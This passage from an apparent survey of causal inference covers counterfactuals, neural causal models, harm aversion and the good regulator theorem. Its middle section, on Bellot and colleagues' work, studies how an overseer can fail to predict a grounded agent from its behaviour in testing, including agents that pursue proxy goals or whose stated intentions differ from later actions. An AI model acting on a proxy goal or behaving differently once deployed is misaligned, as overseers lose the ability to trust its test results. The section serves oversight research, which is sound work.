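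If the variables are uncorrelated, the other model contains an effect that doesn't show up in the observations. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of all patients receive a treatment, and half of both the treated and the untreated patients recover, so the treatment appears useless. But patients may differ in two hidden traits, each present in half of them, independently of the other. Patients with the first trait recover anyway, and the treatment would save those who have only the second. If doctors treat only patients who have both traits or neither, they never treat anyone whom the treatment would save. The records are the same as for a useless treatment, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

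The exceptions are cases where the results of interventions are enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experimental results are enough to answer every counterfactual question about X and Y.

An agent that has learned from its own actions knows more than an observer, because it knows the results of some interventions. It may still have to determine the result of a different intervention from observations and a limited set of experiments. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) lists this among standard problems that have no general solution without assumptions.

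### What assumptions make possible

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it requires combining data from a lower level with assumptions. In the X and Y example, if we know that X causes Y and that they have no hidden common cause, the transition model gives P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.9. In the hospital from the earlier sections, the records gave the drug's true effect when they included severity and nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery.

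Some assumptions are enough even when the graph is unknown. Ibeling and Icard mention that observations alone determine the whole model if every relationship is linear and each variable has its own independent noise that does not follow a bell curve. If the noise is independent and no effects exactly cancel out, experiments can always reveal the graph, even when the relationships are not linear.

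*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures in bits how much information observations can leave out. One of its systems has a root variable, set by a coin toss, and two layers of m variables each. Each upper variable may or may not have an arrow to each lower variable. If nobody intervenes, every variable equals the root, so an observer sees either all zeros or all ones regardless of the arrows. If someone sets an upper variable to 0, the lower variables it points to also take the value 0, and the other lower variables do not change.

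With ten variables in each layer, there are 100 possible arrows, so 2^100 systems produce the same observations. If the arrows are random, no method that learns only from observations can recover the intervention results with a probability above 2^−100, however much data it has. But ten experiments, one on each upper variable, would reveal every arrow if each experiment showed the exact resulting distribution.

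Emadi designed this system to hide its causal arrows, so it is a worst case, in which the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables. Knowing the causal graph reduces the missing information to a constant if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If there are hidden common causes, the missing information can still grow in proportion to the number of variables, even when the graph is known.

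Researchers can in principle test an assumption about the result of an intervention by carrying out the intervention. Assumptions about counterfactuals are harder to check. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

### More expressive networks do not remove the limit

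*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why a large neural network may not learn the true mechanisms from observations, even though it can approximate almost any function. The paper defines a *neural causal model* as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose hidden noise is uniform between 0 and 1. Two of the networks can share a noise input, which represents a hidden common cause.

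Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model makes the same predictions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so except in a set of cases with probability zero, a neural causal model can match all the observations and still be wrong about interventions.

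Greater expressiveness makes the correct model available, along with incorrect ones. One neural causal model can represent X as the cause of Y, and another can represent Y as the cause of X. Both can reach the lowest possible prediction error on the same data, so we can't use that error to choose between them.

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose supplying a causal graph, which determines what inputs each network receives and which networks share noise. They then train two neural causal models with that graph to fit the same data, one while maximizing the effect in question and the other while minimizing it. If both models end up with the same value, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the graph determine it uniquely. Otherwise, the effect remains open.

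In the hospital without severity, the graph has an arrow from treatment to recovery and a hidden common cause of both. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models would estimate P(recovery|do(drug)) as 0.27 and 0.77, the bounds from the previous section. If the records and the graph included severity, both models would give 0.70. Because training is imperfect, the two values rarely match exactly, so Xia and colleagues treat a difference below a small threshold as agreement. They tested the method on eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without, and report that the simulations support it. The method still requires the correct graph.

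### Grounded agents

If the same experience fits several causal models, an overseer watching an agent in training may not know which of them guides its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much the overseer can still predict. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal structural causal model, which may differ from the real environment, and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They make no claim about how the agent works internally.

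They call the agent *grounded* in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts the results of each of its own decisions there. In symbols,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the variables, the subscript d for the intervention do(d), and the hat for the agent's internal model. This is a demanding standard of competence, which an agent might reach through reinforcement learning in that environment.

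Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called decision 0 and decision 1. The patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The AI is grounded, and its developers are considering using it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table compares two internal models, A and B, that the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome with decision 0, then with decision 1.

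| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, both models | Outcomes with blood pressure fixed, model A | Outcomes with blood pressure fixed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

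Models A and B agree on everything that happens in training, where decision 1 is better. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them and the models still agree. The other three types never appeared with a blood pressure of 1, so the training data doesn't limit what a model can predict for them at that pressure, and A and B predict very different results.

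In this example, model A describes the real environment. An AI with model A would keep choosing decision 1, and 80% of its patients would do well. An AI with model B would switch to decision 0 because model B predicts that 80% of patients would then do well, but only 20% would. Both AIs would have behaved identically and competently in training, and both have the goal of patients doing well.

### When an overseer can rule out a decision

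Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives an exact test for whether an overseer can rule out a decision after an intervention do(z). In the simplest case, the agent observes nothing before it decides and the outcome is 0 or 1. The expected outcome of decision d must then lie between

P_d(z, Y=1) and P_d(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d(z).

The lower limit is the share of patients who would have had the value z anyway and who do well. Of the patients who would have had a different value, a share of 1 − P_d(z) of all patients, anywhere from none to all might do well after the intervention.

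In the medical example, 60% of patients would have had a different blood pressure without the intervention. With decision 0, 20% of all patients had a blood pressure of 1 and did well, so the expected outcome after the intervention is between 0.2 and 0.8. With decision 1, that share is 40%, so the expected outcome is between 0.4 and 1.

The overseer can rule out a decision if some alternative has a higher expected outcome in every internal model that fits the data. This means the smallest possible *preference gap*, the alternative's expected outcome minus the decision's under the agent's own model, must be positive. The gap could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for decision 1 over decision 0, and as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for decision 0 over decision 1. Since neither number is positive, the overseer can't rule out either decision.

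Both limits can be reached. In Model B, the gap for decision 1 over decision 0 is exactly −0.4. A gap of −0.8 for decision 0 over decision 1 requires another model, in which types 2, 3 and 5 all do well with decision 1 and badly with decision 0 once their blood pressure is fixed.

The limits change if the agent observes some context c before deciding, such as the patient's age. For each decision, consider what would happen in the training environment if the agent always made it. Let k be the share of cases with both the context c and the value z, g the share that also have a good outcome, and m the share with any value other than z. After the intervention, the expected outcome in context c lies between

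g/(k + m) and (g + m)/(k + m).

The limits have denominators because the intervention might also change how many patients have context c. The overseer can rule out a decision if its upper limit is below the lower limit of some alternative. If no alternative meets this condition, the data always fit one internal model under which the decision is better and another under which an alternative is better.

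Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the overseer can rule out at least one decision and *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two decisions. When there are more, weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decisions ruled out include all the dangerous ones.

To apply the test to the hospital example, suppose that an agent is grounded in the hospital and the hospital introduces a medicine that makes every case mild. Let p be the share of patients who were mild in training. Mild patients recover 90% of the time with the drug and 80% of the time without it. The expected recovery rate with the drug is at least 0.9p, and the rate without it is at most 0.8p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.2p. The overseer can be sure that the agent will prefer the drug only if 0.9p exceeds 1 − 0.2p, which requires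 p to be above about 91%, but p is 50% in the original hospital.

The drug helps patients with either severe or mild illness, but the overseer doesn't know what the agent's internal model predicts for a patient whose illness the new medicine has reduced from severe to mild. Such a patient might respond differently from one whose illness was mild to begin with.

### Other changes to the environment

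Training in several environments makes an agent easier to predict. For example, the planned change might fix two variables, and the agent might also be grounded in an environment where one of them is already fixed. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem combines the limits from all the training environments by using the tightest ones.

But if the agent learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, and not how it changed, the overseer can't rule out any decision. The smallest possible preference gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the training data were.

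Some information about the new environment can help. In another version of the medical example, the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. Both the AI and the overseer know the new percentage but not the mechanism behind it. For patients with a blood pressure of 1, the lower limits on the preference gap are about −0.55 for decision 1 over decision 0 and −1 for the reverse. The theorem used to calculate these limits is not exact, so the AI may be more predictable than they imply.

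Bellot and colleagues also examine whether an overseer can infer what a grounded agent believes about the fairness of its decisions. They define the *fairness gap* counterfactually, as how much the agent's expected utility for people in one group would change if those people had belonged to another group. If the expected utility for the first group is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4, and the data can't narrow this range. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour alone cannot show that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even approximately fair. The data do restrict what the agent could believe about whether its decisions cause harm, although they don't usually settle it.

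### Which assumptions narrow the range

The most useful extra assumptions concern causal structure. If nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and outcome in the AI's internal model, the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 are representative of everyone whose blood pressure the second drug fixes at 1. Half of those patients did well with decision 0 and all did well with decision 1, so the AI would certainly choose decision 1.

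This assumption is false in the example's real environment, because the patient's type influences both variables. The prediction about the AI's choice would still be correct if the AI itself made the assumption, because the choice depends on the structure of the AI's internal model. Knowing the true causal graph therefore helps an overseer predict the choice only to the extent that the AI's model has the same structure, perhaps because somebody gave it that information.

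Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption is also enough to narrow the range. The assumption is that blood pressure and outcome have no hidden common cause among patients with the same value of some observed variable.

Other changes make the assumptions more realistic but widen the range. For example, an agent may be only approximately grounded, or it may have learned a *proxy goal*, which usually agrees with the measured outcome but is not identical to it. The table shows how the lower limits on the preference gap change in the medical example with blood pressure fixed at 1.

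| Assumption about the agent | Decision 1 over decision 0 | Decision 0 over decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, and pursues the measured outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Predicted probabilities may be off by a total variation distance of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy goal is met in at least 90% of cases with a good measured outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy goal may be unrelated to the measured outcome | −1 | −1 |

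### What this means for testing

These results limit what an overseer can conclude from good behaviour in testing. The medical AI could choose the better treatment in every test and still choose the worse one after the second drug arrives. Repeating the tests would not help, since the AI already predicts their results perfectly. A useful test would have to include patients whose blood pressure somebody has fixed. If the AI learned from those cases too, it would be grounded in the new environment, and the overseer could work out its choice.

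Another option is to ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because an agent's answers may not match its later behaviour.

Their analysis also assumes that the agent knows about the change, since it compares the decisions when blood pressure is already fixed at 1. An agent that didn't know about the second drug would keep choosing decision 1. The overseer could easily predict this behaviour, but not its results. The limits on expected outcomes apply to the real environment as well as to the agent's internal model, so the overseer could conclude only that between 40% and 100% of patients would do well.

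The limits may understate how predictable real agents are, because they cover every internal model that fits the data, including very contrived ones, without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one. If training strongly favours simple models, a real agent may be much more predictable than the worst case. To rely on this, an overseer would need evidence about which models training favours.

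The limits may be too optimistic in other respects. They assume unlimited data, so an overseer with a small sample faces additional uncertainty. They also assume a system without feedback loops, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the limits may be unreliable where feedback is important.

### Do agents maximise utility under their own model?

The assumption that the agent chooses whatever its own model predicts to be best is a strong one. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may not be rational and consistent enough to satisfy it. Richens and colleagues state that current agents do not satisfy the standard rationality assumptions. They add that describing an agent as a maximiser may reveal little about what it has learned, because some world model and utility function may fit even a policy that acts completely at random.

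A weaker assumption is that the agent reliably avoids a decision only if an alternative is better by more than some margin λ. The overseer can then rule out a decision only if the smallest possible preference gap exceeds λ instead of zero. Suppose 95% of the hospital's patients were mild in training. After the new medicine arrives, the gap in favour of the drug is at least 1.1 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.045. The overseer can predict that the agent will give the drug if λ is 0.02, but not if λ is 0.05.

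Richens and colleagues suggest another weaker version, for agents that pursue goals. The agent's chance of reaching each goal, according to its own model, must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The agent can plan imperfectly, but its behaviour must still be largely consistent with a single model.

Without the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, an overseer would generally learn less from testing, because the overseer needs that assumption to rule out decisions. An agent that doesn't maximise utility could still be predictable for a different reason, such as following a fixed rule. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI trained never to take a harmful action, whatever the action's expected utility. An overseer who knew that the AI would keep to this rule after the environment changed could rule out any action that the AI recognised as harmful.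 But if recognising harm means predicting what an action will do, the AI's judgement in the new environment again depends on its causal model.

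## Why do counterfactuals need more than interventions?

A hospital could run perfect trials of a drug and still not know whether a patient who took it and did not recover would have recovered without it. No trial shows both outcomes for the same patient, so answering such a question generally requires a structural causal model.

### Infer, intervene, predict

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

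1. Infer the hidden noise from what happened, replacing P(u) with P(u|what happened).
2. Change the action and leave every other mechanism as it was.
3. Compute the outcome from the new action and the inferred noise.

In the structural model from the first section, a severe patient recovers with the drug if u is below 0.5, and without it if u is below 0.3. If a severe patient received the drug and did not recover, their u is at least 0.5. The same u is also above 0.3, so according to this model, the patient would not have recovered without the drug either.

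An ordinary world model run afresh gives a different answer because it draws new noise. Starting from "severe, no drug", it predicts recovery with probability 0.3, regardless of what happened to the actual patient. That is the right answer to the interventional question of whether the next severe patient would recover without the drug. A rollout answers a counterfactual question only if it reuses the noise that produced a recorded case.

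### Why the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.6

Another structural model fits the same trials. Suppose severe patients recover with the drug if u is below 0.5, as before, but recover without it if u is above 0.7. The recovery rates are still 0.5 and 0.3. A treated patient who did not recover has u between 0.5 and 1, and three-fifths of that range is above 0.7. The chance that this patient would have recovered untreated is now 0.6 instead of 0.

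No structural model can go outside these limits. Let h be the share of severe patients the drug harms, those who would recover only without it. Since 30% recover without the drug, 0.3 − h recover either way. Since 50% recover with it, 0.5 − (0.3 − h) = 0.2 + h recover only with it. The remaining 0.5 − h recover in neither case. None of these shares can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.3. Half of all severe patients fail to recover with the drug, so the proportion of that half who would have recovered without it is h/0.5, which lies between 0 and 0.6.

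| Share of severe patients who would recover | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Only with the drug | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Only without the drug (h) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| In neither case | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Treated patients who did not recover but would have untreated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The middle column assumes that a patient's two outcomes are independent, and it reproduces the 0.3 that the world model gave with fresh noise.

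Every column implies the same two recovery rates. An experiment can estimate those rates to any desired precision, but each patient has only one observed outcome, so the experiment cannot show which column is correct. This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem at its highest level. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013, first published in 2000) obtained such limits by treating the shares as unknowns and finding the largest and smallest values that the data allow, so the limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Their formulas cover two treatments and two outcomes. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved that equally tight formulas exist for any number of treatments and outcomes.

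*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that measuring another variable can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the severe patients into two equal groups. In the first, 80% recover with the drug and 10% without it. In the second, 20% recover with the drug and 50% without it. The averages are still 50% and 30%, but the drug must harm at least 30% of the second group, which is 15% of all severe patients. For a treated patient who did not recover and whose test result is unknown, the range shrinks from 0–0.6 to 0.3–0.6.

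### Choosing a structural model

With two treatments and two outcomes, the usual choice is *monotonicity*, the assumption that the drug never prevents a recovery. This sets h to 0, which answers every counterfactual question about the severe patients. The assumption is partly testable. Tian and Pearl show that if it holds, the recovery rate when people choose their own treatment must lie between the rates when nobody and everybody receives it. The hospital's data pass this test, because 64.5% recover under the doctors' practice, which is between the 55% who recover when nobody is treated and the 70% when everybody is. A drug that harmed some patients could also pass, so the test cannot prove monotonicity.

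Most world models have many possible next states, a case that monotonicity does not cover. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with four outcomes. The original action gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action gives 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. These outcomes can be simulated by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths for each action and seeing where a random number falls. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the segments run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to outcome 4. No data can distinguish the two orders, yet outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

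Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, a different action could have produced outcome j instead only if it raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. With two outcomes, this implies monotonicity. Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies the condition. It gives each outcome j a score of

log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To compute a counterfactual, one samples noise values under which the observed outcome wins, then swaps in the new probabilities and finds the new winner. In the example, outcome 2 would have occurred again with a probability of about 77%, and outcome 4 would have replaced it otherwise.

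Any transition model with discrete states can be turned into a Gumbel-max model without retraining. Oberst and Sontag used one to look for errors in a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patient records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. Two standard estimates placed it above the policy that had produced the records, but it was actually worse. The average over counterfactual outcomes was just as optimistic. But the counterfactuals also let them identify individual patients, including the 10% who had died and who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these records, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

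A simulator offers a third option, because its random numbers come from a seed and an engineer can replay an episode with the same seed and a different action. This gives an exact counterfactual for the simulator, but not necessarily for the system it imitates. A programmer could write either of the hospital's two structural models as a simulator with perfectly accurate recovery rates. But if the programmer replayed a treated patient who did not recover, with a different action, the patient would never recover in one simulator and would recover 60% of the time in the other.

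### Counterfactuals as an aid to learning

An agent can benefit from counterfactuals even if it never needs to know what would have happened in a particular case, because averages of counterfactuals are interventional quantities. For example, among severe patients who received the drug, the fraction who would have recovered without it is (0.3 − h)/0.5 for the half who recovered and h/0.5 for the half who did not. These average to 0.3 for every value of h, so an error in the structural model's value of h cancels out as long as the model has the right recovery rates.

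Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, used this fact in an algorithm called counterfactually guided policy search. The algorithm infers the hidden circumstances of recorded episodes and tries other actions in them, instead of inventing whole episodes. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and hid each tile from the agent 90% of the time. The moves follow fixed rules, so all the environment's hidden noise is in the starting layout.

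A network that generated layouts from scratch often produced puzzles with no solution. A network that inferred the layout from a full recorded episode was reliable, and using its layouts led to better policies and more accurate estimates of how well policies would do. The test favoured the method because Buesing and colleagues supplied the true rules of movement and gave the network the true layouts during training. They warn that if the inference is poor, the method could attribute bad outcomes to the agent's actions when they were due to bad luck.

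*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent treatment, defines a *counterfactual world model* as one that takes a recorded transition as an extra input and predicts what a different action would have led to under the same noise. It compares this model to a program that edits an existing picture, and an ordinary world model to one that draws a new picture.

Their algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), belongs to a family that improves a policy by making actions with good results more likely. Each algorithm in the family multiplies a direction z, which is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the chosen action more likely, by how well things went afterwards. Luck makes this product very noisy. RLB therefore takes a real trajectory and m − 1 counterfactual versions of it that start from the same state, and compares their total rewards, G. For each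 time step, its estimate of the best direction is

(1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) zⱼ, where bⱼ is the average of G over the other m − 1 trajectories,

and the algorithm adds up these estimates over all time steps, discounting later ones. An older method, RLOO, uses the same formula but draws new noise for every trajectory. Suppose that jumping is worth one point more than standing, and that luck adds or subtracts 10 points. With fresh noise, a jump and a stand can differ by as much as 21 points. With shared noise, they always differ by exactly one.

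Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's estimate is right on average if the counterfactuals are exact, the environment's noise is independent of the policy, and each counterfactual trajectory draws its actions afresh. Any structural model with the correct transition probabilities will do, for the same reason that h cancelled out in the hospital. The choice of model does affect how noisy the estimate is. RLB is guaranteed to be no noisier than RLOO if

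σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter.

Here σ_luck measures how much the total reward varies with the noise after averaging over actions, and σ_inter measures how much the noise changes the relative merits of the actions. With four trajectories, σ_luck must be at least 3.8 times σ_inter. An imperfect counterfactual model can bias the estimate, but the bias is at most proportional to the model's error in predicting rewards.

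They also prove that a counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. The ordinary model has to learn the distribution of the noise, whereas the counterfactual model can infer much of the noise from the recorded transition. In the worst case, this advantage holds when the noise takes very many values or has a much larger effect than the actions. Training this way requires pairs of outcomes with the same noise, which usually only a simulator can supply. Without such pairs, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates images by gradually refining random noise. They run it backwards on a recorded frame to recover the noise, then forwards with a different action.

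The experiments support the theory in the settings it describes. In a simple guessing task, RLOO performed much worse as the environment's noise increased, but RLB did not. In another task, many agents shared one reward, so each agent's noise consisted of the other agents' choices. There, RLB with true counterfactuals needed so many extra trials that it performed worse than another method, CCA. RLB with a learned counterfactual model avoided those trials and outperformed CCA.

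The last test was Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. The table gives averages and spreads across 15 training runs.

| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, true simulations | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, learned world model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
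| RLB, learned counterfactual model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

RLOO's average is worse, but its spread is so large that a few failed runs probably account for much of the difference. RLB may help here mainly by failing less often. The game also suits the method unusually well, because the obstacles appear at random whatever the player does.

### Which decisions depend on a counterfactual?

None of these algorithms needs the correct structural model, because they search for the policy with the highest expected reward, and expected reward depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each action. If the hospital wants as many recoveries as possible, it should give severe patients the drug whatever the value of h, since 50% is more than 30%.

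Blame is different because it concerns one case that has already happened. Oberst and Sontag note that a malpractice claimant has to show that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach in care. Suppose a doctor negligently withheld the drug from a severe patient, who did not recover. The probability that the drug would have saved the patient is (0.2 + h)/0.7, which is between 29% and 71%. Because this range includes 50%, a court cannot determine from clinical trials whether the drug would more likely than not have saved the patient.

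Tian and Pearl examine a rule courts have often used, which assigns responsibility if exposure more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of at least one half that the exposure caused the harm. But the rule is conservative, since withholding the drug multiplies the risk of not recovering by only 1.4, and the patient's claim would fail even if the probability of causation were 71%.

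### Harm as a counterfactual

Researchers disagree about whether a decision-maker should care about h before acting. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that it should. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but with treatment 2, half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

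They define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment, counting cases where the person would have been worse off as zero. Benefit is the reverse. An action's expected utility, compared with the default, is then its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for slightly more extra benefit. A *harm-averse* agent instead maximises

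expected utility − λ × expected harm,

where λ is above zero.

Their main theorem covers objectives that depend only on the context, the action and what actually happens. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If the user's preferences among the default and two other actions depend on how those actions turn out, then for any such objective, the environment could change so that a strictly harmful action becomes optimal. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not prevent this. For example, designers could count deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1, but if the treatments' mechanisms were then swapped, the agent would prefer the one that causes deaths. An agent that maximises the harm-averse objective does not choose a strictly harmful action in any environment.

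That guarantee assumes that the agent knows the structural model, including after the change. This is a demanding assumption because, as the range for h shows, data from the new environment would not be enough to learn the model. The theorem also proves only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is.

Richens and colleagues tested harm aversion on a model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms at different doses, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the assumption that each patient's hidden noise stays the same at every dose, which cannot be tested in a trial that gives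 different patients different doses.

### The dispute over harm

Dawid and Senn call the use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". They argue that nobody can observe whether a treatment harmed a patient in the counterfactual sense, and that it is questionable whether the unobserved outcome exists. They also object on ethical grounds, because any rule that sometimes rejects the treatment with the higher recovery rate must produce fewer recoveries. If harm aversion led the hospital to withhold the drug from severe patients, 20 fewer of every 100 such patients would recover.

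Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that doctors may prescribe a new treatment that trials have found to be no worse on average than the old one. They meet the accepted standard of care even if the new treatment kills some patients and saves an equal number of others. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore propose an *interventionist* definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same relevant features. They also identify counterfactual preferences that doctors can satisfy using trial data alone, such as giving equal weight to a death caused by treating a patient and a death caused by failing to treat one.

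They were criticising a proposal in *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022). The paper's main example combines a trial with a survey. In the trial, 49% of men survived with a drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men chose to take the drug, and the survival rate was 70% both for those who took it and for those who did not.

The men who chose the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That accounts for everyone who survives when all men are treated, so every man who avoided the drug would have died on it. The men who avoided the drug and survived make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, which accounts for everyone who survives when no men are treated, so every man who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women had almost the same results in the trial, but their survey data imply that the drug saves 28% and harms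 none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a man has reason to hesitate and a woman does not.

In a later reply to Sarvet and Stensrud, Mueller and Pearl maintained that counterfactuals are "vital for effective decision-making policies" and compared them to imaginary numbers, which help in calculating real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the drug example does not need counterfactuals. Among men who would avoid the drug if left to choose, treatment lowers survival from 70% to zero. This is an ordinary average effect in a group that doctors can identify by asking. Letting each man choose would keep 70% alive, compared with 49% if all men took the drug.

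Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement is general. Whenever trial and survey data together show that some counterfactual harm must occur, they also show that the treatment does worse on average, either among those who would choose it or among those who would not. The theorem does not determine how much harm there is. For the hospital's severe patients, neither kind of analysis detects harm, yet h could still be as high as 0.3.

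As Mueller and Pearl point out, h is useful in practice because it shows how much the hospital could gain from a test that identified the patients whom the drug harms. With a perfect test, 50% + h of severe patients would recover. If h is 0.3, the test would raise recovery from 50% to 80%, and if h is 0, recovery would stay at 50%.

For the treatment decision, the remaining disagreement is about values. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) observes that Mueller and Pearl's rule generalises the one Dawid and Senn defend, which is the case λ = 0. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) divides the average effect by the largest possible harm to find how large λ can be before the missing information matters. For severe patients, the limit is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A hospital with a lower λ should give them the drug whatever h is. With a higher λ, the right choice depends on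 h, and the hospital has to measure more about its patients or make an assumption such as monotonicity.

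## Does success at many goals require an accurate world model?

Many capable agents are model-free, meaning that training adjusts their policy directly and they have no component that predicts what will happen. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, because an agent can look at the world at every step instead of representing it. Other researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently competent agent must learn a world model, whatever its design.

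### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at an answer is the *good regulator theorem*. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from the theorem that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate it well. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

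In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If its responses in one state sometimes lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and it can drop all but one of the responses that lead to that outcome. Its response is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

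This is a weak sense of "model". Richens and colleagues note that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can count as one. The standard of success is also odd because it rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad, as in a hospital where no patient ever recovers. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

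Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes a regulator that sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from data. In his repaired version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only then learns which decision it faces. He assumes that it always decides optimally and that its summary is as small as possible. He also assumes that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best choice differs between them for at least one possible decision. The summary must then be equivalent to the probability distribution of the state given the data.

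In the hospital, a doctor might examine a patient and leave a note for a colleague. If the colleague only has to decide whether to give the drug, the note can be blank, because the drug helps both severe and mild patients. But if the colleague has to decide whether the patient gets a bed, on a day when beds may be plentiful or scarce, the note must include the probability that the patient is severely ill. That probability describes only the patient's present state, and the note still doesn't need to include the effects of any treatment.

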